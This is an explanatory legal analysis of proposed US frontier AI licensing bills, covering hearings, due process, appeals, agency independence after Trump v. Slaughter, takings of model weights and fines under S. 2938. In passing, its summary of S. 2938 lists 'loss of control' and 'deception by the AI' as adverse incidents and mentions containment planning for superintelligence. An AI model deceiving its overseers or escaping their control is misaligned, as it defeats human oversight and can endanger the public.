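# License criteria, hearings and appeals in proposed US frontier AI licensing laws

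## What a license decision is in US law, and what process it requires

A licensing law for frontier AI would require developers to get the government's permission before training or releasing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The United States has no such law, but since 2023 senators, House members and an advocacy group have drafted proposals that would create one or something close to it, such as a mandatory review, a registry or a power to order a model off the market. Most of the bills identify frontier models by the computing power used in training, often with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

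The drafts differ on what a developer must prove, who decides, and what a developer can do if refused a license. Existing law already governs much of that last point. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a federal statute of 1946, sets default procedures for agencies and default rules for suing them, which apply wherever a licensing bill doesn't set its own. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process also applies, and Congress cannot override it by statute.

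### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

- September 2023. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a short framework under which an independent oversight body would license developers of advanced models. It was an outline, not a bill.
- April 2024. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, released a model act, meaning a complete draft statute for some member of Congress to adopt. It had a permit system and a new agency to run it. It stayed a draft.
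- December 2024. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to forbid the deployment of certain frontier models without federal approval. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.
- 2025. The Center for AI Policy wrote a second model act, with a much larger role for private auditors. It too stayed a draft.
- September 29, 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Secretary of Energy set up an evaluation program for advanced AI. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and a year later its sponsors were still pressing for a vote, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).
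- July 21, 2026. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 5061, which would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency early access to them. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) lists it as in committee.
- July 23, 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to two committees. It would have the government license the private auditors who check the largest developers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows six sponsors, three from each party, and a bill pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) described.
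- July 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a "kill switch" bill. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It has not passed.
- September 14, 2026. Senate negotiators were working on a draft with a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By the end of the month Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.
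- September 23, 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It has not passed.
- September 29, 2026. Warner asked the Senate to pass a second bill by unanimous consent. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and give that board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, which was enough to block it. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) has his reasons: too much authority for the board and the department, and no role for "independent judges."

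None of these texts is law, and Congress has moved slowly on AI in general. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed one enacted statute as of June 16, 2026, on nonconsensual sexual images. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September. Bills still pending on January 3, 2027 lapse with the current Congress. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats take over the majority (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026).

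### What counts as a license

The APA defines "license" broadly. Under 5 U.S.C. 551(8), as published in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the term covers agency permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters, memberships, statutory exemptions and any "other form of permission". The next paragraph of the statute, as published in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), defines "licensing" to cover the grant, renewal, denial, revocation and suspension of a license. A developer is therefore a party to licensing whether an agency denies its application or withdraws its existing approval.

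The APA defines an "order" as an agency's final disposition of any matter other than rule making, and it expressly includes licensing. It defines "adjudication" as the process of arriving at an order. A decision on one company's license is therefore an adjudication, and the APA's rules for adjudication govern it no matter how much technical or policy judgment it involves.

Registration is on the APA's list, so calling the scheme in Warner's S. 5061 a registry does not take it outside the APA. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer would have to register a frontier model, and would have to hand over the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. It is unclear, however, whether the agency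 would decide anything. If officials must accept every complete filing, the developer does not need their consent, and there is no refusal to contest. If officials can reject a filing or delay acting on it while the fines run, the registration works as a permission, and a court would probably treat the rejection as the denial of a license.

The same test applies to arrangements not based on a statute. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, and the administration followed it with an unpublished framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Whether the APA definition covers it depends on whether a company can in practice go ahead without the government's approval, which outsiders cannot easily judge without seeing the framework.

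The FRONTIER Act's licenses go to independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private auditors of the very large developers. A federal Under Secretary would license and oversee them (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). An IVO that lost its license would have the APA's protections as a licensee, but a developer that received a bad report from an IVO would not, at least at that stage, because the APA governs federal agencies, not private auditors.

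### When the agency must hold a trial-type hearing

Under section 554, the APA requires a trial-type hearing, with witnesses and a neutral presiding officer, only when another statute requires the agency to decide "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". If a licensing bill contains those words, or clearly means the same thing, sections 556 and 557 also apply.

Under section 556, the hearing is presided over by the agency's heads or by an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but by statute can be dismissed only for good cause. Each side can present oral or documentary evidence, rebut the other side's evidence, and cross-examine witnesses as far as a full and true disclosure of the facts requires. The burden of proof falls on the party seeking the order, which is the developer for an application and the agency for a revocation. The decision must be based only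 on the record.

Section 557 governs what happens after the hearing. The judge writes an initial decision with findings and reasons, and it becomes the agency's decision unless a party appeals or the agency takes up the case on its own initiative. If the agency takes up the case, its heads can decide every question afresh. Cruz wants independent judges, but a trial-type hearing provides a fairly independent one only at the first stage. Political appointees can then overrule that judge unless the bill provides otherwise. Section 557 also bars private conversations about the merits between outsiders and the people deciding the case.

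Section 554 exempts some decisions even when a statute requires a hearing on the record. The exceptions include military and foreign affairs functions, matters that a court will later try from scratch, and decisions that rest solely on inspections, tests or elections. The exception for tests could easily apply to an AI bill. If a license depended entirely on whether a model stayed below a set score in a government evaluation of its ability to help build a biological weapon, the agency could argue that the evaluation replaced the hearing. That argument would be much weaker if officials also had to judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, since no test settles that alone.

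These requirements are looser for first applications, which the law calls applications for initial licenses. Section 554 ordinarily bars staff who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it, but that rule does not apply to initial licenses. The agency may also take evidence in writing if this does not harm a party, and may let a senior employee recommend a decision in place of the judge. Congress treated a first application as more like rule making, in which officials need to consult their technical experts, than like an accusation.

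Many statutes require a "hearing" without saying that it must be "on the record", and courts have disagreed about whether they require a full trial-type procedure. In *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978), the federal appeals court in Boston presumed that Congress wanted the full procedure. In *Chemical Waste Management v. EPA* (1989), the appeals court in Washington accepted the agency's reasonable view that an informal hearing was enough, and the Boston court adopted that approach in 2006. Both later rulings relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since overruled, so the question would be open again for a new AI statute. A drafter can avoid the litigation by adding "on the record" to the hearing requirement.

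When a statute contains no hearing requirement, the agency proceeds by informal adjudication, for which the APA requires little. Under section 555, a person whom the agency summons may bring a lawyer, and the agency must give prompt notice when it denies a written application, with a brief statement of the grounds. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corporation* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to let judges add procedures to that minimum. Under the APA alone, an agency could therefore deny a license for a frontier model by letter.

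Section 558(c) adds some protection specific to licenses. When someone applies for a license, the agency must complete its proceedings and decide within a reasonable time. Before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must tell the licensee in writing which facts or conduct may justify the action, and give the licensee a chance to show compliance or come into compliance. The agency can skip both steps if the licensee acted willfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. A license for a continuing activity also stays in force while a timely renewal application is pending. The section does not create a right to a trial-type hearing, and in the case of a dangerous model, the safety exception could let the agency start proceedings without giving the licensee notice or a chance to comply first.

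### What due process adds

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive a person, including a company, of liberty or property without due process of law. A court first asks whether the government is taking away something that counts as liberty or property. If so, it decides how much process is due, usually using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits for several years when officials reviewed his file and stopped the payments. They had sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctors and invited a written reply, and he could have an oral hearing only afterwards. Eldridge argued that the hearing had to come first. The Supreme Court disagreed, and set out three factors that courts still weigh:

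- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedures will produce a wrong result, together with the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost largely because of how the Court assessed the risk of error. The Court reasoned that disability decisions depended mostly on standard medical reports, and that cross-examination would add little to them.

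A dispute over an AI model would resemble his case in some ways. Most of the evidence would be test results and technical documents, which the parties could address reasonably well in writing. The money at stake would be enormous, and the government would point to the harm a dangerous model could do during the proceedings. But methods for testing models are much less settled than a medical examination, so the risk of error is higher, and a developer could argue with some force that it cannot rebut an evaluation it has not seen. A court would probably require that the developer see the substance of the evidence and have a real chance to answer it, but not that live witnesses testify before every adverse decision.

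Whether due process applies depends heavily on whether the developer already holds the license. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a case about drivers' licenses, the Supreme Court held that once a state has issued a license, it may not take it away without due process, since the holder's livelihood may depend on it. A first-time applicant has a weaker case. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a person needs a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to a benefit, not just a hope of receiving it. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), the Court remarked that it had never held that applicants for benefits have such a claim. Several lower courts do recognize one when the statute leaves officials no real discretion.

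The wording of license criteria therefore also affects an applicant's right to a hearing. If a bill provides that the agency "shall" approve any model that meets a list of defined conditions, an applicant who meets them can claim an entitlement to approval. If the agency "may" approve a model when it finds approval to be in the public interest, the applicant probably has no entitlement and therefore little constitutional right to a hearing. Vague criteria thus weaken both a developer's case for approval and its claim to a hearing.

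The distinction between applicants and license holders would be less clear in the first months of a licensing law. A developer already selling a model would technically be a new applicant, but a refusal would shut down an existing product and bar the developer from using property it owns. A court would likely see such a refusal as closer to a revocation.

In an emergency, due process allows the government to act before holding a hearing, as long as it holds one promptly afterward.

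### How a refused developer gets to court

If an agency refuses a license under a statute with no provision on appeals, the developer can sue under the APA. Section 702 lets a person harmed by agency action sue the federal government for relief other than money damages, and section 704 allows courts to review "final agency action" when no other adequate remedy exists. The developer files in a federal district court, which is a trial-level court. Many regulatory statutes send such cases straight to a court of appeals, but this happens only when Congress has provided for it.

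Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an agency action is final if it marks the end of the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A signed denial meets both conditions, but a staff email asking for more tests normally does not. Under *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), a developer may go to court without first filing an internal appeal, unless a statute requires the appeal, or an agency rule requires it and suspends the agency's decision in the meantime. An applicant who gets no answer has a separate claim, because section 706 lets a court compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed. Courts are patient with agencies in these cases, and a judge might not find a delay of months unreasonable, even though it could erase most of a frontier developer's lead.

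When a developer challenges a license decision in court, the judge usually applies the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The leading statement of the test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which insurers challenged the government's decision to drop a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. An agency fails the test if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to explain as a difference of expert opinion. The judge decides whether the agency considered the right factors and explained its decision, rather than whether the model is safe.

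*Camp v. Pitts* (1973) shows how this works for a license application. Investors applied to open a national bank in Hartsville, South Carolina, and the Comptroller of the Currency refused in a short letter, without a formal hearing. An appeals court found his explanation inadequate and ordered the district court to hold a new trial on the whole question. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that no statute required a hearing and that the district court should review the decision on the record the Comptroller had before him. If that record and his explanation could not support the refusal, the court should send the matter back to him.

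Sending the matter back is called remand, and it limits the benefit of winning because the agency can refuse again with better reasons. Section 705 allows a court to grant interim relief by suspending an agency's action while the case is pending. This helps a developer whose license the agency has revoked, because the license comes back into force, but suspending the denial of a first application still leaves the developer without a license. De novo review, in which the court decides afresh, would be far more useful to an applicant, but it is rare under the APA, and drafters who want it must provide for it in the bill.

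After a trial-type hearing, the court applies the "substantial evidence" test, under which the agency's findings stand if a reasonable person could reach them on the hearing record. The two tests are close in practice. The record differs more, because the developer can cross-examine the government's evaluators at the hearing and get their answers into the transcript.

### Who interprets the statute after Loper Bright

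Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now use their own judgment to find the best reading of the statute. They may give weight to an agency's experience, but they no longer have to defer to the agency merely because a statute is ambiguous.

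After *Loper Bright*, courts still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices leniently, and Congress can still delegate to agencies. Congress can direct an agency to define a term, or it can write a flexible word such as "appropriate" into the statute. The court then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of the delegation and reasoned its way to the result.

The definition of a frontier model in Warner's S. 5061 raises questions of both fact and law. The text (U.S. Senate, 2026) sets no compute threshold and covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. If a developer denied that its model met this definition, a court would largely leave factual questions to the agency, such as how well the model performs on a hacking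 test. The meaning of "high levels" and the amount of modification that "could be modified" allows are questions of law. Under *Chevron*, the agency would probably have won any close argument about them. A judge would now decide them independently, unless the bill expressly gave the agency the power to define the terms.

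## Blumenthal and Hawley: the 2023 licensing framework and the 2025 evaluation bill

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a license for advanced AI in their September 2023 framework, but left out nearly everything about how an agency would grant or refuse one. Their September 2025 bill, S. 2938, includes definitions, deadlines and a very large fine, but nothing labeled a license.

### The one-page framework

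The framework, as published by Senator Blumenthal's office, is one page long. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models (the senators' example was GPT-4) or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The body could audit companies seeking licenses. Its staff would follow strong conflict-of-interest rules meant to prevent regulatory capture by the industry.

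These license criteria cover a company's procedures, not its models. A developer would have to test a model before deployment, but the framework sets no standard that the model must meet. Read literally, a company could run thorough tests, find that its model gives useful help with a nerve agent, and still satisfy the testing condition. Its risk management program would presumably have to address the finding, but the framework does not define an adequate program.

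The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) endorsed licensing but argued that a bill must include specific criteria for which systems need a license, and a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk. It also recommended that the licensing body consider three things the framework doesn't mention: the effectiveness and limits of technical safeguards, the security of the model's components against theft, and the model's measured ability to do things like write malware or replicate itself. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, argued that the government needs to define the safety, responsibility and harm it wants AI firms to attend to before it can license them appropriately.

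The framework also has no provisions on hearings for applicants, emergency powers or appeals. It would give consumers a right to notice and human review when a company uses AI to make an adverse decision about them, but it specifies neither for a company that is refused a license.

If Congress enacted the framework as written, the APA would fill most of these gaps, largely to the agency's advantage. The agency could refuse an application by letter, and courts would review the refusal only under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. A first-time applicant would also have little constitutional claim to a hearing, because the framework requires the four programs for a license but doesn't promise a license to every company that has them.

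The APA wouldn't supply an emergency power, because the safety exception in section 558(c) only shortens a procedure. Under section 558(b), an agency may impose a sanction only if a statute authorizes it, and the APA counts the suspension of a license as a sanction. A court would probably infer a power to revoke the license of a company that dropped its testing program, but an order to withdraw a dangerous model would have no clear basis if its developer still maintained all four programs.

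In the framework, the senators also suggested that Congress consider giving state attorneys general concurrent power to enforce the law. This enforcement would fall outside the APA, and a developer with a federal license could still have to defend the same safety program in several state courts with different procedures.

### Whether the oversight body could be independent

In 2023, "independent" had a fairly settled meaning in federal law. It described a commission created by Congress, with several members who served fixed terms and whom the President could fire only for a serious reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

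On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six Supreme Court justices overruled that precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. The case began in March 2025, when President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the causes the statute required, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court ruled against her. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, and that he must be able to remove at will the officials who exercise it for him.

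A licensing body for AI would clearly fall under this rule. The Court pointed to the FTC's power to write binding rules, to investigate companies and decide cases against them in-house, and to sue in federal court. The framework's oversight body would audit companies, decide whether they get licenses and enforce the law against them. The Court said an agency that "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties is exercising executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it." Granting a license is a decision about a private party under a mandate from Congress, and a drafter would probably struggle to describe it otherwise.

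The decision leaves some exceptions, but none fits an AI regulator well. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An AI regulator has no such tradition. The Court also left open whether judges on specialized tribunals outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court, can have removal protection. And it accepted that some bodies Congress creates hold no executive power, such as those that only investigate and inform.

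If a bill gave its commissioners removal protection anyway, a court that struck down the protection would probably leave the licensing system in place. In earlier cases the Court removed only the invalid protection and left the rest of the statute in force, and a footnote in *Slaughter* cites that approach with approval. The agency would likely keep all its intended powers, but the President could fire its commissioners. If Congress preferred no licensing to that arrangement, it would need to include a clause in the bill ending the licensing power if a court strikes down the protection.

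Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but described this danger himself, observing that Congress had given agencies vast powers with little guidance and that "the President can effectively exercise all those powers too." The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) quotes this passage against the decision. If the criteria for an AI license were as loose as the framework's, a President could in practice decide which companies may release models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration, without a licensing statute, effectively restricted deployment of one class of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

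The Congressional Research Service lists other ways a drafter can still provide some independence: Senate confirmation, general procedural rules like those in the APA, a quorum requirement, and a supermajority vote that would need support from minority-party members.

The voting rules could easily backfire in a licensing law. Suppose a five-member board needs four votes to act, and the President fires the two members of the other party. The remaining three can't grant or refuse a license, so if the statute forbids deployment without one, every applicant has to wait until the Senate confirms replacements. A court can order an agency to stop delaying, but it can't supply the missing votes. A drafter who uses such rules therefore has to decide what happens when the board can't act. If applications are approved automatically after a deadline, a President can let models through by removing board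 members, and if they aren't, he can block new licenses the same way.

Procedural rules look more robust. If the bill requires a trial-type hearing, the APA bans private conversations with the decision-makers. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that this ban covers the President and White House staff. The government might now argue that *Slaughter* undermines that holding, since the Court treats an agency's in-house decisions as an exercise of the President's own power. The administrative law judges who would hear the evidence are also less secure than they were. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* may affect them, and the three dissenting justices predicted "chaos" as lower courts work out which other officials the ruling covers.

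Two other designs avoid the problem by moving work out of the licensing agency. Congress could have an independent body test models and report its findings, and leave the decision to an official the President can fire. That official could overrule the testers, but would have to justify the choice to a court with the test report in the record. Or Congress could widen judicial review, since federal judges are the only decision-makers in the process whom the President can't dismiss. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules would easily survive *Slaughter*, but they protect the regulator from industry influence rather than from presidential control.

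### What S. 2938 requires

In their 2025 bill, S. 2938, the senators dropped the independent body and put their program inside the Department of Energy. The President could already dismiss the Secretary of Energy at will, so *Slaughter* does not affect the bill.

The opening of the 2025 bill, as printed by the U.S. Senate, says its purposes are to give Congress empirical data and to ensure that later regulatory decisions are based on testing. The opening does not list keeping bad models off the market as a means of protecting the public.

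Section 3 contains the definitions, and a few of them do a lot of work.

- An "advanced artificial intelligence system" is one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Taking steps to start a training run is enough.
- To "deploy" means to release, sell or give access to the system outside the developer's custody. Publishing a model openly counts, while using it inside the company does not.
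- An "adverse AI incident" includes loss of control, a risk of weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, deception by the AI, and a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets.

The last definition is very broad. Loss of control alone covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which includes any system with an ordinary software bug. This breadth would be a serious defect in a license criterion, because no developer could show that its model never misbehaves. It matters less in S. 2938, where the definition only determines what the Department collects data on.

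Section 4 requires each covered developer to "participate in the program" and to provide, on request, whatever the Secretary needs to carry it out. That may include the system's code, training data, weights, interface software and details of its training and architecture. No one may deploy an advanced system without meeting both duties. Anyone who violates the duties or the deployment ban faces a fine of at least $1 million per day.

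Section 5 requires the Department to set up the program within 90 days of enactment. The Department must offer standardized and classified testing, use attack methods at least as good as those expected in the real world, arrange independent outside assessments where feasible, and give each participant a formal report on the risks it found. It must also recommend containment measures and develop options for government oversight, up to and including nationalization, in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. Within 360 days, the Secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with yearly updates. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

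These sections set no pass mark. The Department must test and report, but the bill gives it no power to refuse deployment based on the results. The bill also provides no hearing or appeal. Some press coverage wrongly described the tests as something a model must pass. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) said that a model could not go to consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and described the fine as a penalty for operating without "government clearance". The bill neither sets safety criteria nor requires clearance. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* was more accurate. It said developers would have to submit information and could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements.

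Leaving out a pass mark is defensible because evaluators have no agreed score above which a model is too dangerous to release. Even the companies admit this. Anthropic (2026), for example, called the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young" in its proposals for federal law. The sponsors chose to gather evidence first and let Congress set standards later. MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, praised this approach in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a way to create understanding now so that the government can act later.

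MIRI's main complaint was that the bill doesn't require disclosure before training or before a company uses a model internally. That is true of the bill's automatic duties. But its definition of a developer includes a company that is only taking steps to begin a training run, and the duty to hand over materials on request isn't tied to deployment. The Secretary could probably request materials quite early, but the bill creates no registry the Department could use to find out which companies to ask. California officials have since gone further than either text. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations for independent testing at all stages of training, development and deployment.

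### Whether participation amounts to a license

S. 2938 is most naturally read as a disclosure law that bans deployment by developers who don't disclose. On this reading, it isn't a licensing law under the APA, because developers don't need anyone's permission to deploy. A developer joins the program, answers the Secretary's requests and may then deploy, even if the Department's report is alarming. The bill also requires the Secretary to recommend "licensing requirements" in the plan for Congress, which supports this reading because Congress would be unlikely to ask for a recommendation on something it had just enacted.

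The bill doesn't define "participate", which might mean enrolling or staying until the testing is finished. If it means the second, the Department controls the release date, because the bill sets no deadline for a test or a report. The Secretary could also keep requesting materials, and a developer that hadn't yet answered the latest request would be out of compliance and unable to deploy. Used that way, the program would work as a license with no criteria, which is worse for a developer than a license with strict criteria. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide what "participate" means without deferring to the Department.

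A developer might not have to risk the fine to get that ruling. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to restore a building lot that it considered protected wetland. The couple disagreed, and they risked penalties of up to $75,000 for each day they waited. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the order was final agency action and that they could sue at once. A letter from the Energy Department stating that a company was not participating, and so could not deploy, would closely resemble that order. A developer that received only silence or another request for data would have a harder time identifying a final agency action to challenge.

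In *Review*, a post on a blog about chemical facility security, Patrick Coyle (2025) criticized the bill for the same potential. Coyle accepted that it gives the Department no power to regulate developers, but called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into a real one, because nothing in it forbids the Department to regulate. The "de facto" label is fair, but the reason for expecting growth is wrong about the law, since an agency needs a grant of power from Congress and can't rely on the absence of a prohibition. If the Department started to demand safety measures as a condition of participation, a developer would have a strong case that the Secretary had exceeded the statute.

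The demands for materials raise a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotel owners show their guest registers to the police on demand or face arrest. The Court objected that owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they were punished for refusing. S. 2938 also lacks this safeguard. The government could answer that the APA already allows a suit, but the fines would run while the suit was pending. The Court has allowed looser rules for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, but frontier AI isn't yet one of them. A simple fix would be to let the developer object in court and start the fine only if the developer loses.

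### Handing over code, data and weights

A frontier model's weights are probably its developer's most valuable trade secret, since anyone who has them can run the model. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and a developer would ask whether section 4 is such a taking.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit its research on health, safety and environmental effects. The law allowed the agency to publish much of this research and to use it when judging competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. Whether the government had taken them depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted them, so the Court grouped the data by submission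 date.

- Before October 1972, the statute made no promise about confidentiality. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy in an industry the government had long regulated, so later use or disclosure was not a taking.
- From 1972 to 1978, the statute promised to protect data that the company marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise would be a taking.
- After 1978, the statute told applicants in advance how the agency would use and disclose their data. Monsanto could accept those terms in exchange for the benefit of registration, or stay out of the American market.

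The decision in *Monsanto* depended on the government's disclosure and use of trade secrets, and a requirement to give secrets to an agency that keeps them confidential is generally not a taking. S. 2938 neither promises confidentiality nor authorizes publication. Coyle objected that the bill doesn't limit how the Department may share the information or whether it can be released under the Freedom of Information Act. The risk of release is smaller than this objection suggests, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, punishes federal employees who disclose them without legal authority. But these laws don't guarantee compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Court held that the Trade Secrets Act alone gave the company no reasonable expectation of secrecy for its pre-1972 data.

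So the bill's silence weakens developers' position, because it leaves them roughly where Monsanto stood before 1972. They could reply that the Court relied partly on the pesticide industry's long history of regulation, which AI lacks. They would also point out that the exchange in *Monsanto* was voluntary, since a pesticide maker could keep its data by not applying. Section 4 of S. 2938 requires everyone who owns or produces a covered system for use in commerce to hand over materials, whether or not they deploy it, and a company that has already trained its model can no longer decline the exchange.

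*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) gives developers a further argument. The government required raisin growers to surrender part of their crop and, citing *Monsanto*, defended this as a condition of selling the rest. The Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government may trade for property. It distinguished *Monsanto* by saying that pesticides are dangerous, while raisins are a healthy snack. If a frontier model might help an amateur build a weapon, a court would very likely treat it like a pesticide, at least for information that bears on the hazard. Test results and safety data clearly bear on it, but the full training data might not, so a demand for all of that data would be easier to challenge.

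Public disclosure would change the outcome. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, which it could then publish. The S. 2938 program is mostly classified, which helps the government, but the bill also calls for independent outside assessments. A developer would have its best takings claim if the Secretary gave its model weights, without binding confidentiality terms, to an assessor that also worked for a competitor.

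A developer with a good takings claim would still normally have to surrender the weights first and seek their value later in the Court of Federal Claims. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused an injunction because the company could sue for compensation afterward. If hackers stole the weights from the Department, the developer would probably get nothing under the Takings Clause, which covers authorized government acts, not failures to prevent theft. A clause that promises confidentiality and restricts access would benefit both developers and the government, because it would give developers an enforceable expectation of confidentiality and make a taking much less likely.

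### The million-dollar minimum

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without making the required report. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. The government sought to confiscate all of it. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offense. It noted that sentencing guidelines capped his fine at $5,000 and that his offense had deprived the government only of information.

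The offense in S. 2938 is also a failure to give the government information, and a developer would press that comparison. But the information matters far more here because it may reveal a risk of mass casualties, and the bill targets companies able to pay for more than 10^26 operations of training. A fine of $1 million a day is modest for a large developer that secretly released a dangerous model, and no court would be likely to call it excessive.

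The minimum fine of $1 million a day is a problem in smaller cases. It applies whether a developer releases a model in defiance of the law or answers a request for documents late. It also applies to a university group that substantially modifies a large open model, just as it does to a giant company, because modifiers count as developers. A month's delay would cost at least $30 million, and the bill doesn't allow a reduction for good faith, small size or a minor breach. Warner's S. 5061 also sets a minimum, but it is a tenth as high. The bill doesn't specify whether a violation involving an openly published model lasts as long as copies circulate. If it does, the developer can never end the violation, and the fine has no limit.

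The outcome is hard to predict because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations, and because courts may judge either each day's fine or the total. The Colorado Supreme Court addressed both questions in 2019 in *Colorado Department of Labor and Employment v. Dami Hospitality*, a case about a motel company that had accumulated $841,200 in daily fines for lacking workers' compensation insurance. It held that the clause protects corporations but that courts should judge each daily fine separately. Under that approach, a big developer's fines for a long violation would be nearly immune from challenge, though a small developer could still argue that $1 million is excessive even for one day.

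An older due process rule may help more. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), railroads faced penalties so heavy that they could not risk breaking a rate law to test it, and the Supreme Court held that the government may not use such penalties to keep companies out of court. Later cases limit the rule to companies that have no other way to get before a judge. S. 2938 doesn't say who imposes the fine, so the government would presumably have to sue, and the developer would get its first real hearing then, probably before a jury. By that time the total could be enormous. Allowing fines of "up to" a set amount, and listing factors for the judge to weigh, would remove most of these objections without weakening deterrence much.

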